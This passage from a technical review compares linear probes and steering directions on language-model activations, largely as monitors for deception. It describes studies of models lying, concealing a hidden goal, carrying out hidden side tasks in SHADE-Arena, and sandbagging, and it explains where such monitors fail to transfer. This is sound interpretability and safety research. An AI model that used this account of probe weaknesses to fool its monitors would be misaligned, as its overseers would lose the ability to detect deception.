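| Asking a language model to rate the text | 0.929 |
| Logistic regression on word counts | 0.914 |
| PCA on differences between randomly paired texts | 0.712 |
| PCA on the positive texts | 0.652 |

The mean difference and the probe did not differ significantly. A classifier that uses only word counts comes within three points of both, so most of these concepts can be identified from vocabulary alone. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their list of concepts leans towards ones tied to single tokens. Deception is less likely to have a distinctive vocabulary.

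The methods also differ in how well they detect rare positives, which matters for monitoring but doesn't show up in AUROC. When Wu and colleagues added 3,600 negative texts, so that only about 1% were positive, the F1 score at layer 10 of the smaller model fell from 0.92 to 0.71 for the mean difference. For word counts it fell from 0.88 to 0.53, and for PCA from 0.77 to 0.16.

### Where the mean difference falls behind

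Henry compared the mean difference with the discriminant and logistic regression on his 17 concepts, in six models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. For each of the 102 combinations of concept and model, he fitted all three methods to the same 400 texts at the same layer and tested them on 100 others. He never split a contrast pair between the training and test sets.

Logistic regression averaged an AUROC of 0.998, the discriminant 0.997 and the mean difference 0.965. Logistic regression ranked the test texts perfectly in 67% of combinations, compared with 17% for the mean difference. However, most of its gains over the mean difference were tiny. It added 0.002 on average in the 54 combinations where the mean difference already reached 0.99, and 0.119 in the 22 where the mean difference scored below 0.95.

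The mean difference failed mostly on four concepts: deception, threat severity, causation and authorisation. On the last three, logistic regression scored at or above its own average, so the activations contained information that the mean difference did not capture.

Both methods did worse than usual on deception. The mean difference scored 0.880 and logistic regression 0.976, and logistic regression did not reach 1.0 in any of the six models. Henry suspects the labels are at fault, because a probe with more weights than training examples should be able to separate the classes. I'm not convinced, because extra weights guarantee a perfect fit only on the training texts. A held-out score of 0.976 could also mean that deception takes more than 400 examples to learn.

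The opposite-meaning negatives in his deception pairs don't explain the score either, because Henry notes that a probe can separate opposites perfectly. Wrong labels would lower the score, and he had found about 72% of the labels reversed in another concept's data. Someone would have to check the deception pairs by hand to find out whether wrong labels are the cause.

Henry also tested PCA on matched pairs, without centring the differences. The mean difference beat PCA by only 0.007 at one choice of layer and 0.005 at another, so random pairing probably accounts for most of the much larger gap in AxBench. The gap in Henry's tests did not shrink as the number of pairs rose from 10 to 200. This agrees with the earlier formula $\bar\delta\bar\delta^\top + \Sigma_\delta$, since more pairs give a better estimate of the sum but don't remove $\Sigma_\delta$.

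Some models need far more examples than others for a stable mean difference. In Gemma-2-2B, estimates from separate halves of the pairs had an average cosine of 0.76, compared with 0.97 in seven other models. By extrapolation, deception and three other concepts would each need roughly 1,270 to 1,490 pairs in Gemma-2-2B to reach a cosine of 0.95. Detection is less affected than the direction, since probes trained on one half of the pairs still classified the other half with an AUROC of at least 0.89.

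Preprocessing can also bias a comparison. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) standardises the activations for logistic regression but uses raw activations for the mean difference. This puts the mean difference at a disadvantage in any model whose activations have a few very large coordinates. The paper's discriminant also shrinks the covariance towards a diagonal matrix instead of a spherical one, so full shrinkage gives the mean difference with each coordinate divided by its variance, not the plain mean difference.

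### Accurate probes with nearly unrelated directions

Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, studied prompts in which the system prompt and the user give contradictory instructions, such as answering in JSON (a data format) or in plain English. They fitted probes to predict which instruction the model would follow. Their discriminant used almost no ridge. The table gives balanced accuracy for each method:

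| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Logistic regression | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Discriminant | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Prompt details, no activations | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

The classifier in the last row is given only which two instructions conflict, who gave each one, and how each was phrased. The mean difference did no better than this classifier in two of the models and barely better in the third. The discriminant did much better in all three, although the Qwen figure comes from the last token of the reply, when the model had already followed one of the instructions.

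In the Llama model, the average absolute cosine across layers was 0.022 between the mean difference and the discriminant, 0.069 between the mean difference and logistic regression, and 0.296 between logistic regression and the discriminant. For random pairs of directions in 4,096 dimensions, the average would be about 0.012. Balp-Straffon and colleagues describe the three probes as equivalent for classification, but a 16-point gap in accuracy doesn't support that.

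Nor do the small cosines show that the probes' scores are unrelated. If the classes share a covariance matrix, the correlation within a class between the mean-difference scores and the discriminant scores is

$$\frac{\Delta\mu^\top \Sigma_W\, \Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta\mu}{\sqrt{(\Delta\mu^\top\Sigma_W\Delta\mu)(\Delta\mu^\top\Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta\mu)}} = \frac{d'_{\text{mean}}}{d'_{\text{LDA}}},$$

the ratio of the two separations. For Gaussian scores, accuracies of 0.81 and 0.97 correspond to separations of about 1.8 and 3.8, which would give a correlation of about 0.47. This is only a rough figure, because the two accuracies come from different layers. But it shows that two probes can agree moderately well on real texts while their weight vectors are almost at right angles.

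All the conflicts in the study are between instructions about format, wording or style, so the results may not carry over to deception. The discriminant transferred poorly even between categories of these instructions. Its accuracy on other categories averaged 0.50 in the Qwen model and 0.56 in gpt-oss-20b.

### From one kind of lie to another

*Beyond Liars' Bench* measures transfer between kinds of deception. The training data include 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a dataset of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. The test data are four parts of Liars' Bench, a collection of lies told by open models:

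- **Convincing Game:** instructions tell the model to convince the user of something false about itself, such as that it is human.
- **Gender Secret:** a model trained to know the user's gender, and to keep it secret, denies knowing it.
- **Harm-Pressure Choice:** in a harmful context, such as a request for help with a bioweapon, the model picks an answer to a multiple-choice question that contradicts its earlier answers.
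- **Harm-Pressure Knowledge Report:** the model denies knowing how to do something hazardous that it does know how to do.

The paper compares five kinds of probe. Besides logistic regression and the mean difference, it tests a two-dimensional subspace with one direction for truth and one for polarity (whether a sentence is affirmative or negated), because a single direction can confuse lying with negation. A polynomial probe adds products of pairs of coordinates. The fifth method is the repeated projection that Boxo and colleagues used. In Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, about two thirds of the way through the layers, the AUROCs were:

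| Method | Convincing Game | Gender Secret | Harm-Pressure Choice | Harm-Pressure Knowledge Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Mean difference | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Truth and polarity subspace | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| Polynomial probe | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| Repeated projection | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| Trained on half of the test dataset | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

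The last row shows that the activations do separate lies from honest replies within each dataset. It isn't a strict upper limit for the other rows, because its probe uses activations taken after a follow-up question about whether the reply was deceptive.

The table is a poor basis for ranking the methods overall, although logistic regression beats the mean difference by 40 points on the Convincing Game. Averaged over the four datasets and two depths, all five methods score between 0.41 and 0.48, which is below chance. The best depth also varies by dataset, so a researcher without labels from the target dataset could not know which layer to use. On Harm-Pressure Choice, logistic regression scores 0.64 one fifth of the way through the layers and 0.31 at the other depth, but on Gender Secret it scores 0.40 and 0.56.

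An AUROC of 0.13 means that reversing the probe's sign would give 0.87. The paper concludes that the model's internal representation of a fabrication is the reverse of its representation of falsely denied knowledge. A simpler explanation is that the probe tracks how much a reply claims. A fabrication or exaggeration claims too much, while in the Knowledge Report data the lie is a denial and the honest reply claims knowledge. Consistent with this explanation, training on omissions alone, which also say too little, worked best of the five training sets on the Knowledge Report data at both depths. Training on all three kinds of lie together did not give the best result on any dataset.

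### Persona coordinates

Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, blame poor transfer on correlations specific to the training dataset. They try to prevent it by limiting what the probe can use:

1. Ask the model ten questions while it plays each of eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a fact checker. Include the default assistant for reference.
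2. Average the layer 14 activations over each character's replies, which gives one vector per character.
3. Run PCA on these vectors and keep the first three components.
4. Project the activations from an ordinary deception dataset onto the three components, and fit logistic regression to the resulting three numbers.

The method was tested on five deception and five sycophancy datasets, mainly with Llama 3.2-3B. For most pairs of datasets, probes fitted to three numbers transferred better than probes fitted to all the coordinates. Some of the three-number probes did worse on new examples from their own training dataset, as expected when the method discards cues that work only on that dataset. The first component also separated lies from honest replies in several datasets without further training.

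The size of the benefit is uncertain. The sycophancy test sets have only 22 to 40 examples. With 11 examples in each class, as in the smallest set, an AUROC has a standard error of about 0.13 at chance. The ordinary probes used scikit-learn's default penalty on unscaled activations, so tuning might narrow the gap. Mahadik and Skapars explored several other families of characters. If they used transfer scores to make their final choice, the reported gains are somewhat too high.

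The result is consistent with Yoo and Skapars' finding that a probe trained on role-play transfers much better when it uses only the right principal components. Persona coordinates have the advantage that finding them requires no labels from the target dataset.

### More data and larger probes

Hollinsworth and colleagues address the same problem with much more varied training data. Their transcripts come from 28 families of tasks, with equal numbers of honest and deceptive examples and controls for length and number of messages. They compare four probes:

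- The linear probe reads one token and averages the scores from several layers.
- A small neural network reads the same token.
- A covariance probe uses the mean and covariance of the activations over many tokens.
- The "axial" probe is a small transformer that reads across tokens and layers.

One test uses SHADE-Arena, in which an AI agent does a harmless task and, in some runs, also has instructions to carry out a hidden side task. After each step, the researchers add a question about whether the agent did anything the user had not asked for. Their score is the difference between the probe's outputs for the answers "Yes" and "No", which cancels whatever the two versions share. The negative examples include earlier steps from the runs with a side task, when the side-task instructions were already in the prompt, so a probe that only detected those instructions would raise false alarms on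 these steps.

On most of the larger models, all four probes scored within 0.05 AUROC of one another. The exception was Kimi K3, where the linear probe scored 0.89, the small network 0.94 and the other two 0.98. Since the small network reads the same token as the linear probe, nonlinearity seems to explain about half of the gap, and reading more tokens and layers could explain the rest. Performance on the three largest models was still improving at about 153,000 training rows, several hundred times the size of a typical deception dataset.

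Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested lies that the text alone can't reveal. In eight models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it, they compared false denials of that goal with honest denials of goals the model did not have. The axial probe's AUROC was above 0.90 for five models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two, and 0.63 for one. Because both classes consist of denials, wording can explain little of this separation. But the model's preference between "Yes" and "No" on a follow-up question did just as well, with a median of 0.913 compared with the probe's 0.908.

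In another test of this kind, on falsehoods about politically sensitive topics in China, all four probes, including the linear one, reached at least 0.98 in every model but the smallest. The paper doesn't test the mean difference or the discriminant, so it can't show whether the choice between linear methods would still matter with a large and varied dataset.

### What a deception probe may be reading

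A language model described the role-play components for Yoo and Skapars, and its descriptions show many cues besides deception that a probe could pick up. One component contrasts medical and leave-related vocabulary with talk of project status, which suggests invented excuses about illness. Another tracks negations, hedges, lists and résumé style. A third depends heavily on an explicit "No", and a fourth on how forcefully the reply is written.

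One of the highest-rated components contrasts denying with admitting. That contrast could plausibly transfer to the insider trading data, where the lie is also a denial. It would help less with sandbagging, where a model can deceive just by giving a wrong answer. These descriptions are a language model's guesses about the cues.

Abhinav Kumar, Chenhao Tan and Amit Sharma made the general argument in 2022 that a trained probe will usually put weight on features that correlate with a concept, even if other features of the activations are enough to identify it perfectly. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that the probe relies on the concept, and removing the probe's direction can remove unrelated information.

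For example, suppose one coordinate measures deception. It is 1 for subtle lies and 3 for blatant ones, and −1 and −3 for the matching honest replies. A second coordinate is 1 if the reply contains a flat denial and −1 if it doesn't. In the subtle cases only the lies contain denials, and in the blatant cases only the honest replies do. The first coordinate separates lies from honest replies perfectly on its own. If subtle and blatant cases are equally common, whether a reply contains a denial is uncorrelated with whether it is a lie.

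The direction with the widest margin is nevertheless $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, which weights denials as heavily as deception. It scores every lie at $\sqrt{2}$ and every honest reply at $-\sqrt{2}$, whereas the first coordinate alone would put subtle cases only 1 from the boundary. The AUROC for subtle cases falls from 1 to 0.875 on new data where denials are equally common in subtle lies and subtle honest replies, but no test on data like the original would reveal this problem.

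The mean difference in this example is (4, 0), which gives no weight to denials. It gives weight to a cue only if the cue differs between the classes on average. Logistic regression with a weak penalty approaches the widest-margin direction, so it can also give weight to a cue that helps only with the hardest examples. This is an argument for a stronger penalty, but the mean difference isn't necessarily safe either, because it would give weight to denials if lies contained more of them on average.

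### Nonlinear methods as a check

If a nonlinear method did much better than linear ones, a single direction would be the wrong tool. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, tested this with recursive feature machines, which work as follows:

1. Fit a kernel ridge regression, which predicts a label from an activation's distances to the training activations.
2. At each training activation, compute the gradient of the prediction, a vector that shows which changes to the activation would affect the prediction most. Average the products of each gradient with its own transpose to get a $d \times d$ matrix.
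3. Use this matrix to redefine distance, so that influential directions count for more, and repeat from the first step.

The method uses the leading eigenvectors of the final matrix as concept directions. For a linear predictor with weights $w$, the gradient is $w$ everywhere, so the matrix is $ww^\top$ and the method returns the ordinary probe direction.

The table below shows accuracies for detecting hallucinations on Llama-3.1-8B. In the transfer column, directions learned from question answering are used to detect hallucinations in general text.

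| Method | HaluEval questions | HaluEval transfer | FAVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, best layer | 92.0% | 78.6% | 62.6% |
| Logistic regression, best layer | 92.8% | 71.0% | 57.8% |
| Recursive feature machine, best layer | 91.6% | 82.0% | 63.9% |
| Linear regression, all layers | 92.9% | 84.0% | 66.1% |
| Recursive feature machine, all layers | 93.8% | 83.7% | 68.4% |

The FAVA results vary by three to five points between random splits, so the differences between methods there are weak evidence. On the transfer test, the nonlinear method beats linear regression by 3.4 points at a single layer, but combining layers improves linear regression by 5.4 points and removes the gap. Linear methods therefore lose little here if they can use several layers. Gao and colleagues' tuned linear probe also matched xRFM, a variant of the nonlinear method, on ordinary concepts.

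Beaglehole and colleagues also tested detection of harmful requests, toxic messages and untruthful text. On the two smaller models, the best detector for each dataset used the nonlinear method in at least one stage. This result doesn't separate the effect of nonlinearity from that of combining layers. Fewer studies directly compare linear methods on harmfulness than on deception. In the closest comparison, by Mohammad and Bayazıt, the discriminant scored less than one F1 point higher than the mean difference.

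### The missing methods

None of these comparisons includes reduced-rank regression or PLS with more than one component. The closest evidence on later components is still the hallucination study by Lee and colleagues.

Henry's data would be a good place to start testing PLS. In the 22 combinations where the mean difference scored below 0.95, the discriminant gained almost as much as logistic regression, so the low scores come mostly from ignoring covariance, which later PLS components correct for. I expect two to five components to recover much of the loss. Better scores there would not show that the result transfers to other datasets, since PLS can use a dataset's surface cues as readily as a logistic probe can.

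DolusChat would suit reduced-rank regression because its labels distinguish fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. A researcher could give each kind of lie its own label column, fit models of rank one to three, and test each on the four Liars' Bench datasets. If the kinds of lie share a direction, the rank-one model should transfer at least as well as a probe trained on the pooled lies. If omissions and exaggerations do point in opposite directions, the rank-one model would have to give them opposite-signed weights, and a single deception score would be the wrong output for a monitor.

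## Directions that detect and directions that steer

Detection scores don't predict how well a direction steers. On AxBench's 500 concepts, a linear probe and the mean difference had almost the same AUROC. But when Wu and colleagues steered the model by adding each direction to its activations, the mean difference scored more than twice as high as the probe. As in the earlier shared-noise example, a direction that cancels noise well may steer poorly.

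### Filters and patterns

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes filters from patterns in brain recordings. A filter is a set of weights that extracts a signal from many measurements, while a pattern describes how those measurements change with the signal. Because a filter also has to cancel noise, it can give a large weight to a measurement that contains no signal.

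One of their examples has two sensors and two classes, with class means at (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0). The second sensor carries no information about the class on its own, but its noise is negatively correlated with the first sensor's, so adding its reading cancels some of that noise. The discriminant is (1, 2), which gives the second sensor twice the weight of the first. The resulting score correlates with the class at 0.92, compared with 0.83 for the first sensor alone. Someone who used these weights to locate the signal would look mainly at the wrong sensor.

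To convert a filter $w$ into its pattern, Haufe and colleagues regress every measurement on the score, which gives

$$a = \frac{\Sigma w}{w^\top \Sigma w}.$$

In the sensor example, this points along (1, 0), as it should. For any discriminant $w = \Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta\mu$, splitting $\Sigma$ into its within-class and between-class parts gives

$$\Sigma w = \Sigma_W w + \pi(1-\pi)(w \cdot \Delta\mu)\,\Delta\mu = \big[1 + \pi(1-\pi)(w \cdot \Delta\mu)\big]\,\Delta\mu.$$

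The bracket is a single number, so the covariance times the discriminant points exactly along the mean difference. The mean difference is therefore the pattern for the discriminant filter. In the earlier two-feature example, multiplying by the covariance turns the discriminant (0.5, 4) into (4.5, 2.25), which is 2.25 times the mean difference (2, 1).

Recovering the mean difference this way doesn't show that the filter is good. The identity holds in the training sample even for a data-piling direction, because $\Sigma_W w$ is zero and only the between-class part of $\Sigma$ contributes to $\Sigma w$.

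Converting a heavily penalised probe to a pattern can mislead. The probe already points along the mean difference, but its pattern is the first PLS loading, (7, 1) in the two-feature example, which mostly reflects noise. Haufe and colleagues warn that a pattern is only as good as the score it comes from, and that it includes anything correlated with the signal, such as the length of the replies.

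In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) compared filters and patterns in image classifiers. They measured the true direction by editing images to add or remove a concept, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions, and recording how the activations changed. The weights of a linear classifier separated the classes better, but the mean difference was closer to the measured change at every layer they tested, on all three datasets. The closer match was expected because the measured change is also a difference between activations with and without the concept.

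Only experiments can show whether the pattern steers better than the discriminant. Adding the mean difference seems a sensible way to change a concept, because it moves an activation the way real examples differ on average. But if a later layer detects the concept by taking a dot product with the discriminant, adding the discriminant would increase the result more than adding any other vector of the same length.

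### Detection and steering along one family

Sadeghi and Becker measured detection and steering along the $\lambda$ family, which runs from the discriminant to the mean difference. They used 13 values of $\lambda$, from 0.001 to 1,000 times the average within-class variance $\tau$, plus the mean difference. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, each at a layer about 44% of the way through the model.

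For truthfulness, the directions were fitted on 2,944 true and false answers from TruthfulQA and tested for detection on 2,938 answers to other questions. Steering was measured by the change in the log-likelihood of the true answer relative to the most probable false one. For sentiment, the directions were fitted on 1,000 Yelp reviews and tested on another 1,000. The steering prompt was the start of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was", and the measure was the change in the log-odds of eight positive words against eight negative ones.

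Sadeghi and Becker compared the directions' steering effects at an equal side effect, measured as the shift in the model's next-token predictions after 200 neutral Wikipedia sentences. They tried each direction at six strengths and interpolated to find its steering effect at the same shift.

Detection AUROC was highest near $\lambda = \tau$, at 0.96 to 0.98, and fell to between 0.60 and 0.89 at the mean difference. Steering was strongest between $10\tau$ and $316\tau$. In all six combinations of model and concept, the best steering direction was closer to the mean difference than the best detector was.

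For sentiment, an intermediate direction also steered 27% to 56% better than the mean difference, even when they chose it on one half of the test data and measured it on the other. However, they had fitted the directions on up to 120 words of each review and steered with only the first 24 words plus the closing phrase. They therefore repeated the experiment with matching texts. The table shows steering effects relative to the mean difference, which counts as 1:

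| Concept and model | $\lambda = \tau$, original texts | $\lambda = \tau$, matched texts | Chosen direction, original texts | Chosen direction, matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | 0.21 | 0.29 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.25 | 0.19 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.64 | 1.30 | 1.07 | 1.87 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 0.76 | 0.22 | 1.31 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.79 | 0.34 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
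| Sentiment, Gemma | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.27 | 0.99 |

With matched texts, the sentiment gain disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. The 1.87 for truthfulness in Gemma is misleading because matching the texts meant dropping an instruction from the steering prompt, which cut the mean difference's effect from 0.56 to 0.19. The chosen direction reached only 0.39. In all six combinations, the best steering direction was still closer to the mean difference than the best detector was.

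Sadeghi and Becker also repeated the original comparison at ten depths with a coarser set of directions. In 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best directions for steering were closer to the mean difference than the best directions for detection. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of the Llama model, where the mean difference did not steer at all. The 60 results come from three models and two datasets, so they are far from independent, and neither dataset concerns deception or harmfulness.

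Most of the pattern follows if the model's behaviour responds only to the part of a push that lies along the mean difference. A direction's effect, relative to that of the mean difference, is then its cosine with the mean difference multiplied by how much harder the model can be pushed along it for the same side effect. Directions at the detection end had cosines of only 0.25 to 0.46, and the model could be pushed 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard along them. This calculation predicted where steering would peak in all six combinations. It underestimated the effect of the intermediate directions for sentiment in Llama and Qwen, so the part of the push at right angles to the mean difference must also have had some effect there.

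Gemma's mean-difference directions detected truthfulness and sentiment poorly (AUROCs of 0.60 and 0.63), but they still steered the model. A detection score near chance is therefore not enough reason to reject a direction for steering.

### Carrying directions to another model

Filters and patterns also need different formulas when a researcher moves them between models. Sadeghi and Becker used neutral text to fit linear maps between the activations of each pair of models. A steering direction $\delta$ is a displacement, so the map from model A to model B sends it to $M_{A\to B}\,\delta$. A probe with direction $w$ scores activations from A. To score an activation from B, the researcher must first map it back to A, so the probe's direction in B is $M_{B\to A}^\top w$.

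With the appropriate formulas, probes kept 81% to 91% of the target probe's above-chance AUROC, and mean differences kept 44% to 93% of the target's steering effect. These two ranges are only roughly comparable, because AUROC changes little near its maximum. The choice of formula mattered more. Gemma's mean difference steered the other two models 62% to 81% as strongly as their own mean differences did when carried as a displacement, but had almost no effect or a slightly negative one when carried as a probe.

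### Steering with PCA and trained probes

Wu and colleagues compared more methods on Gemma-2 models. A language model gave each steered reply three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the score zero.

| Method | Detection AUROC | Steering score |
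|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| PCA on randomly paired differences | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| PCA on positive texts | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The linear probe detected concepts far better than either version of PCA but steered slightly worse. Wu and colleagues tuned the steering strength for each method and concept instead of matching side effects across methods. The ratings for fluency and following instructions partly make up for this, since they fall when steering damages the reply.

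ReFT-r1 trains one direction both to detect the concept and to make the model more likely to write text that expresses it. It detected about as well as the mean difference and steered more than twice as well. The mean difference is therefore a good choice that takes little compute, but it is not the best possible steering direction, and the trade-off along the $\lambda$ family doesn't apply to every direction. Prompting steered better than any of these directions.

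### What this suggests for PLS

PLS with one component gives the mean difference, and adding components moves the direction towards the discriminant. By analogy with the $\lambda$ family, fewer components should be better for steering and more components better for detection. This is an inference, because Sadeghi and Becker did not test PLS and no published study appears to have made the comparison.

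In the two-feature example, the direction fitted with one component points along the pattern. Fitting two components gives the filter, which has a cosine of 0.55 with the pattern, so it would steer 55% as strongly at equal length if only the push along the mean difference mattered. A researcher could use as many components as cross-validation supports for detection and steer with the first weight vector alone, fitted without scaling the coordinates. An intermediate number of components might steer better, but the sentiment results are too unstable to be good evidence for this.

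Heinzerling and Inui's experiments on numbers added individual components to the activations, so they don't test the prediction, which is about the single direction that combines those components.

### Testing whether the model uses a direction

A direction's high detection score doesn't show that the model uses it. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that screens résumés, which may represent an applicant's gender without basing its decision on it. Researchers can test whether a model uses a direction by steering with it or ablating it. In ablation, they remove the direction by replacing $h$ with $h - (w \cdot h)\,w$ for a unit vector $w$, then check whether the output changes.

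Both tests need random directions as a control, preferably with the same side effect. In a further experiment, Sadeghi and Becker steered the three models towards "unknown" on trivia questions. They used the difference in mean activations between questions the model never answered correctly in six attempts and questions it answered correctly at least once. For wrong answers that the model had not repeated consistently across attempts, steering raised the rate of "I don't know" by 44 percentage points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. Random directions with the same side effect raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points, so most of the effect was specific to the direction.

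Steering also corrected some wrong answers, but this effect was not specific to the steering direction. Among wrong answers where at least one other attempt had been correct, steering corrected 11% in Llama, 3% in Qwen and 3% in Gemma, while random directions corrected 6%, 6% and 9%. Without that control, the Llama result might look as if steering had helped the model recall facts.

Ordinary random directions are a very weak control for ablation. At the first layer after the region where a concept forms, Henry found that removing the mean difference reduced the separation between classes by 66.3% on average, compared with 0.07% for random directions. But a random direction in 2,048 dimensions accounts on average for only about 0.05% of the squared length of any given vector, so removing it changes almost nothing, as Henry acknowledges. Nearly any direction related to the concept would reduce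 the separation more. A stronger control would remove another concept's mean difference, or a random direction along which activations vary as much as they do along the concept's own, and check that the side effects match. Henry also measured the effect on activations, which can't establish that the model's behaviour depends on the direction.

An ablation that leaves the output unchanged can be misleading too, because the model may still be using the concept in a form that the ablation didn't remove. Fel and colleagues found that projecting out a direction or applying LEACE in an image model could leave information in the covariance, where a quadratic classifier recovered it. Suppose a coordinate is always 0 for honest replies and 1 or −1 equally often for deceptive ones. Both classes have a mean of 0, so there is no mean difference to remove, but squaring the coordinate separates them perfectly.

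### Why successful steering is not proof

Very different directions can have similar effects. Sadeghi and Becker transferred sentiment directions from Llama and Qwen into Gemma, where the directions had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own mean difference. Both still steered Gemma the right way, with 72% and 70% of the effect of its own direction. They think this is because much of Gemma's mean difference is unrelated to sentiment. Whatever the reason, successful steering with one of these vectors doesn't show that it is the model's direction for sentiment.

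Steering can also work by changing a property that correlates with the concept. If the deceptive training replies are vaguer than the honest ones, adding the mean difference may make the model vaguer, and a judge may then rate more of its replies as deceptive. Random directions wouldn't reproduce this effect, so comparing against them wouldn't reveal the problem. A better check is to fit a direction for vagueness using only honest replies and see whether steering with it has the same effect.

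Adding a direction to a model's activations may change a behaviour other than the one its label suggests. Fel and colleagues point out that a model has to recognise harmfulness to refuse a harmful request. Adding a direction fitted to harmful requests could therefore make the model refuse more often instead of writing harmful text. Either outcome would show that the direction affects behaviour, but the two would support different descriptions of the direction, so researchers should state which they expect before running the test.
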